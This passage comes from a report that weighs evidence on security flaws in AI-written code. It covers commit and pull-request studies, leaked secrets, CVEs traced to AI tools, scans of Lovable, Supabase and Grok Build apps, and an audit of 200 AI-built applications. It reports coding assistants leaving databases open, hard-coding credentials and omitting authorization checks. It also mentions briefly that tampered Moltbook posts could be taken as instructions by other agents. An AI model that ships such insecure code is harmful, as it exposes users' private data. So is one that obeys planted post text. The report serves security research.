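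| Comment in the code | "written with ChatGPT" | Depends on the programmer's candour and rarely marks where the AI's part ends |

Searching for AI-written commits by a single trace, such as the author's account, can miss nearly all of them. In data up to late 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but only 28,154 (3.3%) came from its own account. Most of the others had a signature in the commit message. The total is a minimum, because nobody knows how many commits have no trace. Configuration files reveal more projects but are weaker evidence that Claude wrote any of the code. Of 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file, 63.6% also had a commit that credited Claude.

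The choice of trace also affects which tools and types of work a study covers. Codex had opened 814,522 pull requests in one large data set, but Khosravani and Mockus could find only 843 of its commits. Maintainers often squash a pull request into a single commit when merging it, which can erase the agent's name. Claude Code showed the reverse pattern, with only 5,137 pull requests. New features made up 45% of the classified pull requests by Devin, another coding agent, but only 21% of its direct commits, which were more often bug fixes.

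When a commit lacks an AI agent's signature, researchers cannot yet tell from the code whether an agent wrote it. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) hid the signatures on commits from 1,226 established projects and trained detectors to identify the agents' work. Agents had written about 6% of the commits. When the best detector flagged a commit as an agent's, it was right only a third of the time. It relied mostly on the length of the commit message, which was typically 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for humans.

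As in Barrak and colleagues' comparison, the "human" group in these studies therefore contains some AI-written code, which narrows any measured difference. Suppose that AI-written changes have twice as many flaws as human ones, and that AI wrote 30% of the changes labelled human. The flaw rate in the group labelled human is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 times the true human rate, so the measured ratio is 2 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.5. This assumes that credited and uncredited AI code are equally flawed, which may be wrong. People who leave an AI signature in place may be less experienced than those who remove it, or may work on projects that require disclosure.

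### Files that credit an AI

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and "using GitHub Copilot" and got 82,413 results. They removed duplicates, documents, files in other languages, and 586 files where the phrase was not in a comment, which left 7,117 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. CodeQL, GitHub's static scanner, reported at least one finding that matched an entry in the CWE list in 861 of these files (12.1%).

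Schreiber and Tippe did not scan comparable files that weren't credited to AI, so there is no matching figure for human-written code. That figure also counts flaws per file, which makes longer files look worse. The share varied more by language (16–19% for Python, about 9% for JavaScript) than by tool.

People, rather than the AI, may have written some of the flawed code. The researchers treated everything after the crediting comment as AI-written, but the first finding typically came 43 lines after it. Some of the findings are also not security risks in the ordinary sense. One common type in ChatGPT's Python code was a failure to release a resource, such as an open file, after use.

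The paper's comparison of tools is unreliable. It reports one flaw per 1,739 lines of Copilot's Python code and one per 399 lines of ChatGPT's, and recommends Copilot for Python on that basis. But dividing the paper's line totals by its flaw totals gives about 163 lines per flaw for Copilot and 229 for ChatGPT, which reverses the ranking. Over 90% of the files were attributed to ChatGPT, and all of them predate today's coding agents.

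### Agents and people compared by pull request

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares pull requests by AI agents with those by people, which Schreiber and Tippe did not do. It covers 33,596 pull requests by Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and 4,027 by people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). Kraishan searched the added lines of 8,933 of these pull requests for patterns that suggest eight types of flaw, such as passwords in code and SQL queries built from user input. Some of these pull requests were never merged.

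At least one insecure pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Hard-coded credentials explain much of the gap, appearing in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones. Claude Code was the exception among the agents, with at least one pattern in 9.5% of its pull requests. But that rate is based on only 241 pull requests, about 23 of which contained a pattern. Claude Code's changes were also much larger, with a median of 495 lines compared with 52 for people.

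Kraishan also compared patterns per added line and found negligible differences between agents and people. But the test ranks pull requests by density, and more than nine in ten have a density of zero, so the result depends almost entirely on whether a pull request has any pattern. For Claude Code, the effect size of 0.05 matches the gap between the shares of pull requests with any pattern, 9.5% and 4.6%. The study therefore supports a conclusion about flaws per change but provides little evidence about flaws per line.

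Differences in projects and tasks also make the human and agent pull requests harder to compare. All of the human pull requests come from 810 projects that agents also worked on, but only 9,750 of the agents' 33,596 come from those projects. Developers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may keep the risky ones for themselves.

For merged pull requests, Kraishan checked whether anybody later reversed the change:

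| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differ clearly from people. A pull request counts as reverted if a later commit mentions a revert and touches the file that the pull request changed most, so some of those commits may have reversed something else. Khosravani and Mockus, who examined commits rather than pull requests, also found mixed results. Maintainers reverted Claude Code's commits less often than human ones (1.1% versus 1.6%) and those of OpenHands, an open-source agent, more often (1.4% versus 1.0%).

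Reverts are a poor guide to insecure defaults because people reverse changes that cause visible trouble, and an unprotected table causes none. Kraishan's eight types also don't cover missing permission checks. If an agent had added the sports club's `profiles` table without row-level security, the scan would have counted the change as clean.

### Passwords and keys in commits

A "secret" is any password or key that gives access to a service. A secret in a public commit is exposed as soon as the commit is online, even if nobody ever deploys the program. Deleting it in a later commit does not help, because the old version stays in the history. Owners often fail to revoke exposed secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of the secrets leaked in 2022 still worked.

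GitGuardian, which sells software that detects leaked secrets, found secrets in 3.2% of public commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits on GitHub. The 1.5% includes AI-assisted commits, so it is not a human rate. More importantly, both rates are per commit, and Claude Code's commits are larger. In the projects that Horikawa and colleagues studied, the median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines, 2.9 times the human median of 21. If the commits in GitGuardian's data differed in size by as much, Claude Code would have leaked fewer secrets per changed line than average, since its leak rate per commit was only 2.1 times as high. This comparison is rough because the projects in that study were older and more active than most on GitHub, and because a secret usually gets in through one configuration file, however long the commit is.

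Developers who use Claude Code probably also differ from those who don't. They may more often be writing programs that call AI services, which need keys. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. It also says that the gap "should not be read as a simple tool failure", because developers still control what they publish.

Kraishan's data also suggest a higher leak rate for Claude Code. Hard-coded credentials appeared in 3.3% of its pull requests (about eight), compared with 2.2% of human ones and 0.5% of those by Codex and Cursor. A high leak rate for Claude Code, if it is real, would therefore not show that agents in general leak more than people.

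### Flaws per developer, per change and per line

Companies that sell security tools have published larger ratios, which are easy to misread. The example below uses invented numbers for a developer's monthly work before and after she starts using an agent.

| | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines written | 2,000 | 16,000 | 8 |
| Pull requests | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| Flaws | 2 | 20 | 10 |
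| Flaws per pull request | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Flaws per 1,000 lines | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The developer now produces ten times as many flaws, mostly because she writes eight times as much code. Her code has 25% more flaws per line and her pull requests are four times as long, so the average pull request contains five times as many flaws.

A security team that has to fix the flaws faces ten times the work. The ratios nearer the bottom of the table are more relevant to whether the agent writes worse code, though counting flaws per line makes wordy code look better. If the 16,000 lines deliver only four times as many features as before, each feature has 2.5 times as many flaws. None of the studies in this section measures flaws per feature.

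Apiiro, a company that sells application security software, published data from its corporate customers in 2025 as *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities*. The fourfold figure compares the commits of developers who used assistants with those of developers who did not. The tenfold figure is the growth in monthly security findings from AI-generated code between December 2024 and June 2025. These findings increase as more developers adopt assistants, even if each developer's code stays the same. Dividing ten by four therefore does not give the change in flaws per commit, and the tenfold figure is not a rate per developer. Outsiders cannot calculate that rate because they cannot examine the customers' code.

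Another widely repeated figure comes from CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Ganglani (2026), for example, writes in *Vibe-Coded Apps Security Audit* that code accepted without review has "2.74x more vulnerabilities". In its 2025 report, CodeRabbit compared 470 open-source pull requests with and without signs of AI authorship, and said that security issues were *up to* 2.74 times as common in the AI group. That is the highest ratio among several categories of flaw, not an average. It is based on issues per pull request, so it would rise if the AI changes were larger, and it is not specific to unreviewed code.

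The companies that published these figures have a commercial interest in them. That does not make the figures wrong, and GitGuardian carefully qualified its own, but the companies choose which ratio to headline. When AI increases output, a count of security problems per developer or per change will nearly always look worse than a count per line.

### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI

All of these studies rely on scanners, which flag code that may be harmless. The Vibe Security Radar, a project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, starts instead from confirmed, published vulnerabilities, mostly with CVE numbers. According to Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar*, the system finds the commit that fixed each flaw, then uses `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced the flaw. It checks that commit for signatures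 of 40 AI tools. If it finds one, the system uses a language model to analyze the fix and assess whether the AI-assisted commit caused the flaw.

The newest available count, from Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, is 78 vulnerabilities for 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them of high or critical severity. The project had scanned 46,831 published advisories and found a fix for 24% of them. *Bad Vibes*, an April article from Georgia Tech, gives a total of 74.

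Several of the recent entries are insecure defaults as this report defines them. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, let its owner list who could message it through one chat service, but it accepted messages from everyone if the list was empty. In MyTube, a video program, a stranger could become an administrator by registering a passkey, a substitute for a password. The code in both cases carried Claude Code's signature. So assistants do introduce such errors into software that other people install, though the count does not show how often.

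The 78 cases are 0.17% of the 46,831 vulnerabilities. Hanqing Zhao, one of the project's researchers, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that this count is a lower bound and that the remaining vulnerabilities were not necessarily human-written. OpenClaw, for example, has more than 300 advisories and was apparently built largely by AI, but most of its AI signatures are gone, and the team could confirm only about 20 cases. Based on projects like this, Zhao estimates that the true total is five to ten times the count, or roughly 400 to 800 vulnerabilities, though OpenClaw may have lost more signatures than most projects.

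The count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Growth in the amount of AI-written code could explain much of this rise without any decline in quality. Khosravani and Mockus found that, in projects with at least one AI-credited commit, the share of commits crediting an AI, excluding other bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The timing does not match exactly, because people usually discover a flaw some time after it is written. A few heavily examined projects can also change the total, and five of the ten newest entries on the Radar's page concern OpenClaw.

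The ranking of tools is equally hard to interpret. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases, partly because they leave the clearest signatures, as Zhao told Georgia Tech. Codex's name often disappears when maintainers merge its work, so Codex would look safer by this method even if it wrote identical code.

Tracing a flaw to its origin is also error-prone. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) calls automatic attribution unreliable because tools that trace the lines changed by a fix often identify the wrong commit. Missing access rules are especially hard to trace because the fix adds a new line, so there is no faulty line to follow back. The Radar's language model should catch some wrong attributions to AI, but it examines only commits with an AI signature and cannot recover cases that the tracing step missed.

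The Radar also covers only flaws published with a fix, so it misses most individual websites. The GitHub studies miss many of these sites too, because they have no public repository. Lovable, however, did receive a CVE record for the missing access rules in its customers' applications.

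## Live applications found open to anyone

Small websites seldom have a public repository, but anyone can test a running site from outside by visiting it without signing in and recording what it returns. For a site on Supabase, the researcher's program uses the site's public key to request a table, as a stranger could request the club's `profiles`, and checks whether any rows come back. Supabase's *Aikido*, which describes one such scanner, explains that finding the key does not by itself prove that the site is insecure, because visitors are supposed to have some access with it.

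Four security companies published large scans of running applications in 2026. They selected sites and defined "open" differently, so their headline rates range from about 5% to 95%.

### Databases that strangers could read

UpGuard, which had found the open Power Apps lists in 2021, published *Everything Everywhere* on 23 September 2026. According to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, UpGuard drew on BuiltWith, a catalogue of the technology behind websites, and the Chrome UX Report, Google's public data on sites that Chrome users visit, to list about 300,000 websites that use Supabase. It then used each site's public key to request a table named `users`. Anyone could read tables in 16,326 databases, and 9,104 of those held personal data. According to Antipov's *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* (2026), some of the affected services also handled messages and payment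 information.

Those counts are about 5.4% and 3.0% of the sites, but the shares are approximate because two sites can use one database. The true share of open databases is probably higher, since the test could miss tables with other names, such as the `profiles` table where the sports club keeps its members. Few people mean to publish a whole table of users, so a search for `users` should return fewer harmless results than a search for any readable record. Even so, only 56% of the readable databases held personal data.

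Crissy Field, a security company in Hamburg, looked only at applications built with Lovable. It worked with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt, which reported the results in early November. According to *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026), the company found 159,041 Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from December 2025 to September 2026. It then examined those that store their data in Supabase.

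| Group | Number | Share of Supabase projects |
|---|---|---|
| Lovable projects in the archive | 159,041 | |
| Projects that use Supabase | 34,545 | 100% |
| Sites that send database records on the first visit, without a login | 24,664 | 71% |
| Sites whose readable records include email addresses | 7,403 | 21% |

The 71% mainly reflects how these applications work. Because the browser queries the database directly, anything meant for signed-out visitors has to be readable without a login. The sports club might keep its match dates in a table called `fixtures`, which should be public. A scanner would read that table the same way it reads home addresses from the open `profiles` table, so someone would have to look at the contents to tell that `fixtures` is correctly public and that exposing `profiles` is a serious mistake.

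Email addresses are a better sign of a leak, but Crissy Field warned that they do not give a confirmed leak rate. Some belong to test accounts, and others are contact addresses that the owner wants people to see.

The company therefore also used a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, to pick out sites with privacy-sensitive records. It flagged about 4,000 sites at a confidence threshold of 85%, according to Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*. The threshold applies to the program's confidence score, which can differ from how often it is right. The flagged sites are roughly 11% of the Supabase projects and 2.5% of all the Lovable projects in the archive. Ganglani describes them as 15.9% of all Lovable apps that use Supabase, but 15.9% of those apps would be about 5,500. The percentage fits the 24,664 sites that sent records on the first visit.

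Some of the flagged data was clearly private. Cornelißen lists a forum with more than 80,000 profiles and 200,000 chat messages, over 1,000 records with passport numbers, and 280,000 emails that one business had sent to its customers. Crissy Field made only read requests and did not download whole databases, so the collections may be larger than these counts.

The scan probably also missed open databases, because its count of sites with email addresses appears to include only those that sent records on the first visit. If the club's website opened with a login page and requested `profiles` only after the treasurer signed in, the scan would have missed it, even though a stranger could still have requested the table directly. Crissy Field also left out applications that use the database service Lovable introduced in late 2025.

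None of these shares describes Lovable applications in general. Lovable's own count on Backlist is 50 million projects, so the archive sample covers about 0.3% of them. Common Crawl mostly finds pages that other pages link to, so the sample favours sites that somebody wanted others to visit. Cornelißen also reports a smaller test from May 2026 with a much higher rate, in which Christopher Helm checked 670 German websites and found almost half of their Supabase databases open.

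### Applications that open without a login

Red Access and Claroc looked for a different mistake, in which someone publishes an internal tool and leaves the whole application open to anyone with the address. The database rules might be correct for a public website, but the owner did not intend the tool to be public.

In May 2026 Red Access, an Israeli company, reported 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*. Red Access found them while researching how employees use AI tools without permission. Axios checked several applications itself and found internal financial information from a Brazilian bank, details of a health company's clinical trials, and unredacted conversations between a British supplier of cabinets and its customers.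 Red Access also described a hospital application with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients.

The companies behind the tools objected. Base44 said Red Access had withheld the addresses Base44 needed to investigate, and that the owners of two of the applications had made them public deliberately. Lovable also said it had received no addresses. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said public applications are supposed to be accessible and that users can make them private with one click.

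Many people publish an application because they want strangers to use it, so the 380,000 can't all be assumed to be mistakes. But that does not explain why a hospital would publish notes about its patients. Red Access said that some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting. In those cases, the insecure default came from the platform, and the code may have done exactly what its owner asked.

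Even the number of sensitive applications is uncertain. TheRouter's *AI-Coded Apps from Lovable, Replit, Base44 Expose Corporate Data on Open Web* describes the 5,000 as applications without authentication and says that about 40% of them held sensitive information. That would be about 2,000 applications, or 0.5% of the 380,000 assets, compared with 1.3% in Axios's version.

Claroc's scan covered a more clearly defined set of applications, those made with Grok Build, an app builder from SpaceXSI, formerly xAI (Le Monde Informatique, *Grok Build*, 2026). A user describes an application to the chatbot Grok and can publish it from the same conversation. Each application gets its own `grok.me` address made of random-looking words.

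An address like that is hard to guess but does not stay secret. A browser has to look it up in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book, before opening it, and some services collect records of such lookups. In 2018, Continella and colleagues found some of their S3 buckets in similar records. Claroc found 43,601 Grok addresses this way and tried 43,551 of them, according to *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026). Of the 37,571 applications still online, 35,578 (94.7%) opened without a login.

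Most of these were games, calculators and landing pages. Claroc estimated that about a tenth contained sensitive or internal information and that 650 to 800 held private data. It found a list of more than 3,500 hospital employees, a clinical briefing on a patient in intensive care, and a timesheet application with 18 passwords in its code. Staff of SpaceXSI and its sister company X had built 24 of the open applications, including a sales map covering 594 customer accounts. Internal material from 30 other organisations, six of them in the Fortune Global 500, was also open, according to 凤凰网's *Grok Build被曝数据暴露* (2026).

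SpaceXSI and Claroc disagree about the default sharing setting. SpaceXSI says that applications stay private until their creators publish them and that its employees' accounts start with "Only you" selected. In the paid account that Claroc tested, the publishing screen already had "Anyone with the link" selected. Both can be right if employees and customers had different settings. But if employees' accounts had always started with "Only you", then the staff who built the 24 open applications must have changed the setting themselves. In that case, a safer default for customers would not prevent every such exposure.

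Claroc also had Grok build two applications with invented data. The first was a contact list where visitors could add records without signing in. The second was a customer list for a sales team of four, with a Google login. Like the invoice shop, it authenticated users but did not check whether they were authorized, so an account that the team had never invited could sign in and then read, change and delete customer records.

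Two applications are too few to show how often Grok makes this mistake, but they reveal a gap in the main scan. Claroc did not sign in to other people's applications, so it counted the 1,993 that required a login as closed, although some may have let in anyone with a Google account.

### Comparing the headline numbers

The table compares the four scans. The last column gives the narrowest available count of private or sensitive data as a share of the sites in the second column.

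| Scan | Sites | What counted as open | Open | Private or sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpGuard | about 300,000 that use Supabase | a stranger could read tables | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| Crissy Field | 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase | records arrived without a login | 71% | about 11% |
| Red Access | 380,000 public assets | the application was public | 100%, by selection | 0.5–1.3% |
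| Claroc | 37,571 live Grok applications | the page opened without a login | 94.7% | about 2% |

The last column varies much less than the one before it, so most of the gap between 5% and 95% comes from how each company defined "open". News reports often don't make these differences in definition clear. MovilZona's *Grave problema de seguridad* (2026), for example, describes the 24,664 sites in Crissy Field's scan as having "open databases", although many of the sites may only have been showing visitors their public content.

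The first two rows come from different tests, so they do not show that Lovable applications are about four times as likely as other Supabase sites to expose private data. UpGuard asked for one table name, whereas Crissy Field examined whatever records the site sent and then made further requests. UpGuard's sites also include applications built with Lovable.

All four rates also include applications that store no private data, such as Claroc's games and calculators. The sports club's treasurer would want to know what share of the applications that do store private data leave it open. That share must be higher than the rates in the last column, perhaps much higher, but calculating it requires knowing what the closed applications contain, which an outsider cannot see.

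### CVE-2025-48757 and the dispute over responsibility

The CVE record for Lovable began with a smaller scan by Matt Palmer. In March 2025 he reported that 170 of 1,645 Lovable applications (10.3%) had the same flaw, according to *Bad Vibes Code*. Strangers could reach data such as email addresses, phone numbers and keys for other services through 303 endpoints on those sites, according to Plushcap's *superblocks lovable vulnerability explained how 170 apps were exposed*. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor, and had an interest in finding faults in Lovable, but his test needed only the public key, so others could repeat it.

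MITRE published CVE-2025-48757 on 30 May 2025. The record, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), describes insufficient row-level security in Lovable up to 15 April 2025. Without signing in, strangers could read or write database tables on the sites Lovable generated. The record gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and classifies it as incorrect authorization (CWE-863).

Lovable disputes the CVE record, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. A CVE record normally describes a flaw in a product, but here the rules were missing from 170 separate databases. Lovable can change what its product writes in future, but that does not repair sites that customers have already published. It also cannot always know which tables a customer wants to be public. Palmer did not find this flaw in the other 1,475 applications, which suggests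 that using Lovable did not inevitably lead to an exposure, although some of those applications may have had no private data.

The argument is weaker when the customer cannot read the rules. The club's treasurer describes a website, and Lovable writes the table and either writes or omits its policy. If the policy is missing, he would have to notice that in a language he does not know, on a site that seems to work. Lovable sells to people because they cannot program, and says on Backlist that 80% of its builders come from non-technical backgrounds, so it can hardly rely on them to check its SQL.

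Lovable later added a security scanner. *Bad Vibes Code* quotes Palmer's complaint that it checked only whether a table had a policy, not whether the policy was right. If so, a policy with the condition `true` would pass while leaving the table open.

The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026. Lovable described the Crissy Field findings as an industry-wide problem, and its documentation still made users responsible for ensuring their applications were secure enough, according to Cornelißen. Microsoft at first took a similar position on Power Apps in 2021.

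Palmer's 10.3% is close to the share of Supabase projects that Crissy Field's classifier flagged about a year and a half later. The two teams counted different things and used different samples, so the similar figures do not mean that Lovable's applications stayed equally insecure. Palmer's sample was applications showcased on Lovable, according to social media posts that Intruder collects, whereas Crissy Field used a web archive.

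### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. Its founder said he had vibe-coded it without writing a single line himself, according to *AI 批量造 App，也在批量埋雷*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体). In early 2026, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that Moltbook's misconfigured Supabase database let anyone read and change its contents.

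The database held about 1.5 million API tokens, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents. API tokens work like passwords for programs, so a stranger could have used them to post as any agent on the site. With write access, the stranger could also have altered existing public posts. Other people's agents would later read some of these posts and might treat the text as instructions, so a false post could have done more harm there than on an ordinary forum.

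There were about 43 tokens for every email address, so the number of people who owned the 1.5 million tokens was probably much nearer 35,000, if most of them had registered an address. Moltbook could cancel and reissue every token, but it could do nothing about private messages that someone had already copied.

Moltbook is one of the clearest cases of an insecure default in AI-written software because its founder said that AI wrote the code. But without an assistant, he might have hired a programmer, who could have made the same mistake, or Moltbook might never have existed.

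AI-built applications can also have incorrect access checks. In February 2026, Taimur Khan reported 16 flaws in an application for writing exam questions and managing grades, which Lovable featured on its Discover page. According to Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable*, the flaws exposed the data of more than 18,000 users, and some of the generated logic had the permissions backwards.

### Whether an assistant wrote the fault

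Few owners of exposed sites have explained how they built them. According to *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026), UpGuard blamed applications built by AI coding agents for the open databases it found. But UpGuard's list of 300,000 websites includes any site that uses Supabase, whether a person or an assistant wrote it.

AI-built databases would account for many of the exposures even if assistants were as careful as people, because assistants now create so many databases. AI agents create 60% of new databases on Supabase, according to Knight (2026), in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*. If they left databases open at the same rate as everyone else, they would also be behind 60% of the new open databases. The relative risk depends on how far their share of the open ones differs from that:

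**relative risk = (agents' share of open databases ÷ 0.60) ÷ (others' share of open databases ÷ 0.40)**

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose agents had created 75% of the new open databases. The formula gives (0.75 ÷ 0.60) ÷ (0.25 ÷ 0.40) = 2, so an agent's database would be twice as likely to be open as one created another way. If agents had created 55%, the result would be about 0.8, so an agent's database would be less likely to be open, even though agents had created most of the open ones. The 60% applies only to new databases, whereas UpGuard's scan included older ones, and some databases that agents did not create may still contain SQL that an assistant wrote.

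Crissy Field and Claroc could be fairly sure that an app builder had produced the sites they tested. Their samples therefore contain no hand-written sites for comparison, and an outsider usually cannot tell which sites on the same database platform were hand-written.

People made this mistake on Supabase before app builders became popular. A developer writing a book about Supabase, published in 2024, found an application leaking all its clients' personal data. In the O'Reilly chapter *Avoiding Unwanted Data Manipulation and Undisclosed Exposures*, he blamed careless SQL and said that such problems arise when people assemble code from Google, Stack Overflow or ChatGPT without understanding it. An assistant may therefore have contributed to some of these earlier cases. DeepStrike (2025) reported in September that hundreds and possibly thousands of organisations, including some large enterprises,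 seemed to use Supabase in ways that left them exposed. It did not attribute these errors to AI. Neither source gives a rate, but they show that open tables are not limited to AI-built sites.

Some incidents involve AI companies but not access rules written by AI. 钛媒体 reports that in April 2026 a researcher using the name weezerOSINT showed that anyone with a free Lovable account could read other users' source code, database credentials and conversations with the AI. The OECD added the case to its database of AI incidents because Lovable is an AI platform that handles AI chat histories and code, according to the OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026).

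The flaw was in Lovable's own service, not in the applications it generates. Lovable first denied a data breach and blamed unclear documentation about what "public" meant. It then said it had accidentally reopened access to chats on public projects in February while unifying its backend permissions, according to a statement on CommunityOne. Researchers had reported the problem through HackerOne, a service that handles such reports, but HackerOne's staff closed the reports because they thought the access was intentional. Lovable's engineers may have used an assistant to make the February change, but the company did not say so in its explanation. The case therefore provides little evidence about the access rules Lovable writes for its customers.

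It is also easy to confuse products that have AI features with products that AI built. heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps* reported in February 2026 on AI applications that had left user data publicly accessible. The article said it was "reasonable to assume" that many such applications had been built with AI, because vibe coding was becoming more common. That may be true, but the article gives no evidence of how the leaking applications were built.

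### Causes and scale compared with older exposures

Most of these failures resemble ones that people made without AI. Supabase's older settings left new tables open until someone added a rule, much as MongoDB once let anyone connect without a password. Some Grok users assumed nobody would find an obscure address, as some S3 owners had assumed about their buckets. The biggest change is that people with less technical knowledge can now make these mistakes. Opening a bucket to the public used to require a cloud account and some knowledge of its settings, but someone using an AI coding assistant can now publish a database without knowing they have one.

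The typical exposure in an AI-built application also seems to be smaller than a conventional one, though there are many more of them. In the largest cases that Crissy Field described, strangers could read hundreds of thousands of messages or emails, while Deep Root's bucket held data on 198 million voters. Large conventional exposures still occur. *Massive GovTech breach leaks 42 million documents* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an open database at CitySourced, a government technology supplier, exposed 42 million documents, thousands of them full of personal information. One conventional failure can therefore expose more records than thousands of small club websites. But researchers can warn one company quickly, whereas the 9,104 databases with personal data in UpGuard's scan may have thousands of owners, many with no security staff.

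Nobody knows how much of this data strangers have taken. Handelsblatt reported that thieves could have exploited the Lovable weakness for at least a year, according to Cornelißen, but this does not show that anyone did. Claroc confirmed only that the Grok applications were open, and Popular AI notes that it is unknown whether anyone else collected their data. The intruders who wiped MongoDB databases in 2017 left ransom notes, but someone who copies a Supabase table with its public key leaves the table and the website unchanged, and the request looks like any other visitor's.

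Cornelißen warns that if anyone could retrieve personal data from an application, its owner in the European Union may have to report this to the authorities within 72 hours of finding out, even without proof that data was stolen.

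## A source-code audit of 200 deployed applications

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited the source code of 200 live applications that AI had written almost entirely. It traced each flaw to the commit that introduced it and kept only the flaws that came from an AI. The audit therefore established both who wrote the faulty code and that the code was deployed. Scans of live sites show that an application is open but rarely reveal who wrote the faulty code, while studies of public repositories can often identify the author but not whether the code ever ran on the internet.

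### How the researchers chose the applications

The team searched GitHub for traces of two tools, Claude Code and Lovable, and narrowed the results in steps.

| Step | Repositories left |
|---|---|
| Contains a trace of Claude Code or Lovable | 74,800 |
| Is a documented application or tool with 500 to 1 million lines and 10 to 5,000 commits | 38,078 |
| Began with an AI commit, and AI wrote at least 90% of its commits and of its lines | 9,041 |
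| Is a web application | 8,695 |
| Has a working public address | 984 |
| Random sample for the audit | 200 |

The researchers chose the 90% threshold because projects below it still contained a substantial amount of human-written logic. The threshold gives them much better evidence of authorship than a scan of live sites can. But they identified AI commits by signatures, so a project qualified only if its owner had left the signature on nearly every commit. A signature also covers the whole commit, including any lines a person edited before committing them.

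### Four AI audits and a human check

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GitHub Copilot, running GPT-5.3-Codex, each audited every application twice, once with security instructions published by OpenAI and once with a popular open-source collection that also uses static scanners. The 800 audits produced 11,150 findings, many of them duplicates. The team merged the duplicates and checked who had introduced each flaw, which left 2,125 candidates.

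Another AI agent then tested whether each candidate was exploitable. It checked whether a user's input could reach the faulty code, looked for anything that would block an attack, and tried to write a harmless request to the live site that would trigger the flaw. This left 1,287 candidates. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each one and kept 1,186.

The team also discarded many findings that scanners commonly report. The rules in an earlier version of the paper exclude missing security headers, missing rate limits, and outdated libraries whose vulnerable code the application never runs. A flaw counted in this audit is therefore usually more serious than a typical scanner finding in Shaw's comparison of cloud configuration.

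### How many applications had flaws

The audit found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 applications (91.0%). Given the sample size, the share among all 984 live applications is probably between about 86% and 94%. Deng and colleagues rated 65.77% of the flaws as high or critical. They found broken access control in 64.0% of the applications, including a platform for healthcare providers where it exposed a large amount of customer information. They also found a flaw that let a stranger run commands on an application's server and take full control of it.

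These percentages are much higher than the shares of sites that outside scans found exposing private data, partly because the auditors could read the code and looked for every type of flaw. The 91% includes flaws such as cross-site scripting, which do not by themselves leave a database open. The 64.0% includes applications whose access-control flaws let strangers do only minor things, so it is not the share that exposed personal data.

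Deng and colleagues revised the paper substantially, and some of the results changed:

| | Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written applications in the collection | 10,517 | 9,041 |
| Confirmed flaws in 200 applications | 1,471 | 1,186 |
| Applications with at least one flaw | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Flaws rated high or critical | 76.7% | 65.77% |
| Applications with broken access control | 75.5% | 64.0% |

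The overall rate barely changed, but the shares for severity and access control each fell by about 11 points. The finding that most of these applications had a flaw is therefore more reliable than the breakdown by type or severity.

In the earlier version, applications with up to 2,000 lines of code had an average of 2.1 flaws, while those with more than 100,000 lines had 13.2. But the smallest applications had about 27 times as many flaws per line as the largest. A small site like the sports club's would therefore probably contain fewer flaws than the average application in the audit, but its code would not necessarily be better.

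### Missing checks and bad settings

The auditors found 339 access-control flaws, of which 261 were in backend code, 77 in frontend code and only one in configuration. The typical flaw was therefore a check that the agent wrote badly or left out, rather than a wrong value in a settings file.

How strongly the audit supports the claim that assistants write insecure defaults depends on the definition of a default. This report counts both unsafe settings and omissions that leave a system open until someone acts, and many of the 339 flaws fit that definition. If only unsafe settings counted, the access-control results would contain almost no insecure defaults. A tool that checked only configuration files would have missed nearly all of the flaws.

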